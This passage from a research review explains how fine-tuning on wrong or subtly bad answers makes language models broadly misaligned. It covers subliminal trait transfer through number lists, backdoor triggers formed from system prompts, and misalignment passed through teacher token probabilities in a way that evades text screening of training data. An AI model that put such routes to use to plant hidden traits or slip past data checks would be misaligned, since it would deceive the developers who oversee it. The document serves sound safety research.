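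Correct examples only weakly counteract wrong ones, because the model already gives the correct answers a high probability. If it gives the correct one of two possible answers a probability of 95%, the two effects cancel out when 5% of the examples are wrong. With a higher share of wrong examples, fine-tuning at first moves the model toward the wrong answers. The persona feature in GPT-4o also became more active when 5% of the examples were wrong, but the share at which the effects cancel out depends on how confident the model was before fine-tuning, so the match may be a coincidence.

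The main weakness of this account is that it does not predict which prompts are similar. The formula gives no reason why requests for code should share gradients with questions about dinner guests. Researchers have to measure K, and the explanation is hard to refute if they measure it only afterwards.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues took a step toward predicting this spread by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted the internal representations of test prompts in much the same directions as those of training prompts. The shifts were more similar when the two sets of prompts overlapped more in the original model, at least when measured at the last token of each prompt. This agrees with Li, Dai and colleagues' finding that prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers. However, activations are only a stand-in for gradients, and a similar shift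 need not be equally harmful on every prompt.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Subliminal learning is the clearest case of a common tendency in data that looks random. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for example with a system prompt telling it to love cats.
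2. Have the teacher respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing lists of numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on those requests and responses.
4. Ask the student about the trait, for example which animal it likes best.

The student often shows the teacher's preference, even though the lists contain only numbers. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student can also become more likely to show traits similar to the teacher's.

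*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to one direction in the model's activations. The system prompt moves the teacher's activations in this direction, and fine-tuning on the teacher's lists gradually moves the student's activations the same way. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the lists, almost none of the preference passed to the student. The preference did pass when they replaced the system prompt with this direction.

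They also compared preferences for 16 animals. Students tended to learn preferences for the same animals that the original model could be steered to prefer. Steering had no effect for four animals, and students did not learn those preferences either. Students even learned random directions from teachers steered with them, but this produced no recognizable trait.

The gradients from the teacher's lists contained a small but consistent component along the direction, as they must for 6,000 small pushes to add up. But the optimizer also matters. When Blank and colleagues trained students with plain gradient descent, the students reached a similar training loss without acquiring the trait. A small fraction of the adapter's parameters had very large gradients, which outweighed the consistent component. The optimizer Adam prevents this by scaling the step for each parameter separately. Other researchers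 report that students can acquire the trait under plain gradient descent with careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They found that subliminal learning was strongest at an intermediate adapter rank and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. In one experiment, the teacher model had a preference for wolves, and the student model was trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt.

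| Adapter rank | Answers that mention a wolf |
|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

When Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt at test time, the rate at rank 32 fell to 12.9%. Most of the effect depended on what the adapter did at the word "Qwen" in that prompt. An ordinary system prompt had become a trigger, much as the formatting instruction had for models trained on a mixture that included insecure code.

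Subliminal learning is therefore too fragile to be the general explanation of emergent misalignment. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that it also works mainly when teacher and student share a base model. Many experiments on emergent misalignment do not meet this condition. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned other models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on subtly wrong answers written by GPT-4o, and all of them became misaligned. The human-written chemistry answers that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues took from a forum also caused misalignment. In these cases the content of the answers must have been responsible.

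Hidden traces could still add to the effect when a model learns from wrong answers written by a copy of itself. Askin and colleagues found that a misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment without writing anything. The student wrote its own answers to harmless prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token. This passed on more misalignment than ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Changing the prompts but not the teacher changed the amount of misalignment, but which tasks and subjects showed the most still depended on the teacher. A developer who screens only the text of the training data would miss this route.

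### Why a broad change can beat a narrow one

Shared weights explain how misalignment could spread, but a model could in principle learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo and colleagues asked why fine-tuning seldom has this narrow effect. They first identified a direction in a model's activations for the broader misalignment, by subtracting the average on aligned answers from the average on misaligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made that model misaligned. Directions from models trained on different subjects were very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Removing a direction found in one model also realigned models trained on other subjects.

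They then tried to train a model that gave bad advice only on medicine. Mixing bad medical advice with good advice on many other subjects failed, but penalizing changes in the model's answers on other subjects, measured by KL divergence, worked. This let them compare the narrow solution with the broad one.

- The broad solution is more efficient, since it lowers the training loss more for a change of the same size in the weights.
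- The broad solution is more stable. Random disturbances to it raise the training loss less.
- The broad solution changes the model's predictions on pretraining text more, for a change of the same size in the weights. Soligo and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining made the direction important.

An example with invented numbers shows why efficiency matters. Suppose fine-tuning has to raise the tendency to give bad medical advice by one unit. A unit of weight change raises it by 3 along a general direction and by 1 along a medical direction. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights 0.3 along the general direction and 0.1 along the medical one. The general direction supplies 0.9 of the effect, and it also changes answers on other subjects. If a penalty blocks the general direction, the weights have to move a full unit along the medical one, about three times as far. Clarke and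 colleagues' regression model of dilution rests on a similar trade-off between a feature that needs little weight change and one that needs more.

This account fits well with the other two, because the general direction may be a persona that the model learned in pretraining, and gradients from many different bad answers would add up along it. Askin and colleagues' experiments with an artificial language also suggest that pretraining matters. When they included more "misaligned" examples in pretraining, later misalignment on a hard task spread further.

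Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a firm theoretical basis, that they have not used them to predict how an untested dataset will generalize, and that they ran no pretraining experiments to check their explanation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues searched through learning-rate schedules and found no safer solution at a similar loss. Their result is independent support, but it too covers only financial advice.

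Results from training on insecure code are the strongest evidence against the idea that the broad solution is easier to learn. That idea predicts that misalignment should appear no later than skill at the trained task. Schreiber and Goldstein found that DeepSeek-V3.1 became detectably misaligned only after it had largely learned to write insecure code, and Domingues and colleagues found almost no misalignment on the standard questions in models trained on insecure code. For many models, the narrow solution to this task seems easy enough to learn. A broad tendency might still grow from the start and stay too weak to detect, but testing this would require an independent measure of that tendency.

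### Different predictions for the same experiment

The accounts overlap, and all of them could be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions about random errors, dilution and model size.

| | Random errors in a minority of answers | Adding correct answers | Using a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden author | More mistakes on other subjects, but little malice | Misalignment stops below a threshold, or falls steadily if each answer may have its own author | More misalignment if the model recognizes bad authors better, less if it also recognizes innocent explanations |
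| Shared gradients | Little change, because most pushes cancel | Misalignment falls most on prompts similar to the added ones | No clear prediction |
| Ease of learning | Little change, because no general rule fits the errors | Misalignment falls, or survives only on prompts like the bad examples | Depends on how well the model has learned both the general tendency and the narrow task |

Training on random errors would be the most informative test, and the multiple-choice experiment proposed earlier would do this. All three accounts predict few malicious answers when 20% of the options are wrong at random. Only the hidden-author account clearly predicts that the model will become less accurate on unrelated subjects, because a careless author makes mistakes on every subject. Researchers would therefore have to measure factual errors and harmful answers separately.

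That expectation reverses when every answer is wrong. Someone guessing on four-option questions has a 75% chance of getting each one wrong, so the chance of getting 100 in a row wrong is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. An author who gets all 100 wrong must know the right answers and avoid them, so even randomly chosen wrong options would be evidence of deliberate deception. The ease account makes the same prediction, because "choose something false" is a simple rule that fits every example. The errors also wouldn't cancel out, because every answer pushes the model away from the truth. This may be why wrong answers that a model disbelieves cause so much misalignment even when their content is harmless.

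The evidence on dilution rules out the simplest version of each account. A single author with one threshold cannot explain why misalignment survived 95% clean data when the prompt contained a formatting instruction, so the author would have to vary with the prompt. Summing the pushes from a single training step cannot explain why clean examples strengthened a backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, since clean data should only weaken it. The formula can explain this result when applied over many steps. Without clean data, the model fits the bad examples using the features of the task, so the gap G shrinks and learning stops. Clean examples of the same task keep G from closing, so the bad examples continue to change the model until it has learned the trigger.

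The ease account explains this result better, because clean data penalizes the general solution and leaves the trigger as the easiest alternative. But it does not easily explain why studies differed in how much clean data they needed. Soligo and colleagues could not confine the effects of bad medical advice to medicine by adding good advice on other subjects, whereas Kaczér and colleagues removed most misalignment with only 5% ordinary examples. They had selected examples to which misaligned models assigned low probability, so each one probably opposed the general direction strongly. A theory of dilution would have to include each example's effect on that direction as well as the number of examples.

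Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads mainly within a task, yet retraining on correct answers from almost any task and subject brought it close to zero everywhere. Similarity between prompts would predict that the correction also spreads mainly within a task. A return to the model's usual persona, or a general direction that almost any correct example opposes, explains the difference better.

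Results from models of different sizes do not yet favour any account of how wrong answers spread. Fine-tuning on insecure code consistently misaligned only the largest open models, which fits the idea that larger models are better at recognizing a malicious programmer. But fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned very small models too, perhaps because bad advice is easier to recognize as harmful. A fair test would compare models of several sizes with the same pretraining data, each trained until it had learned the narrow task equally well.
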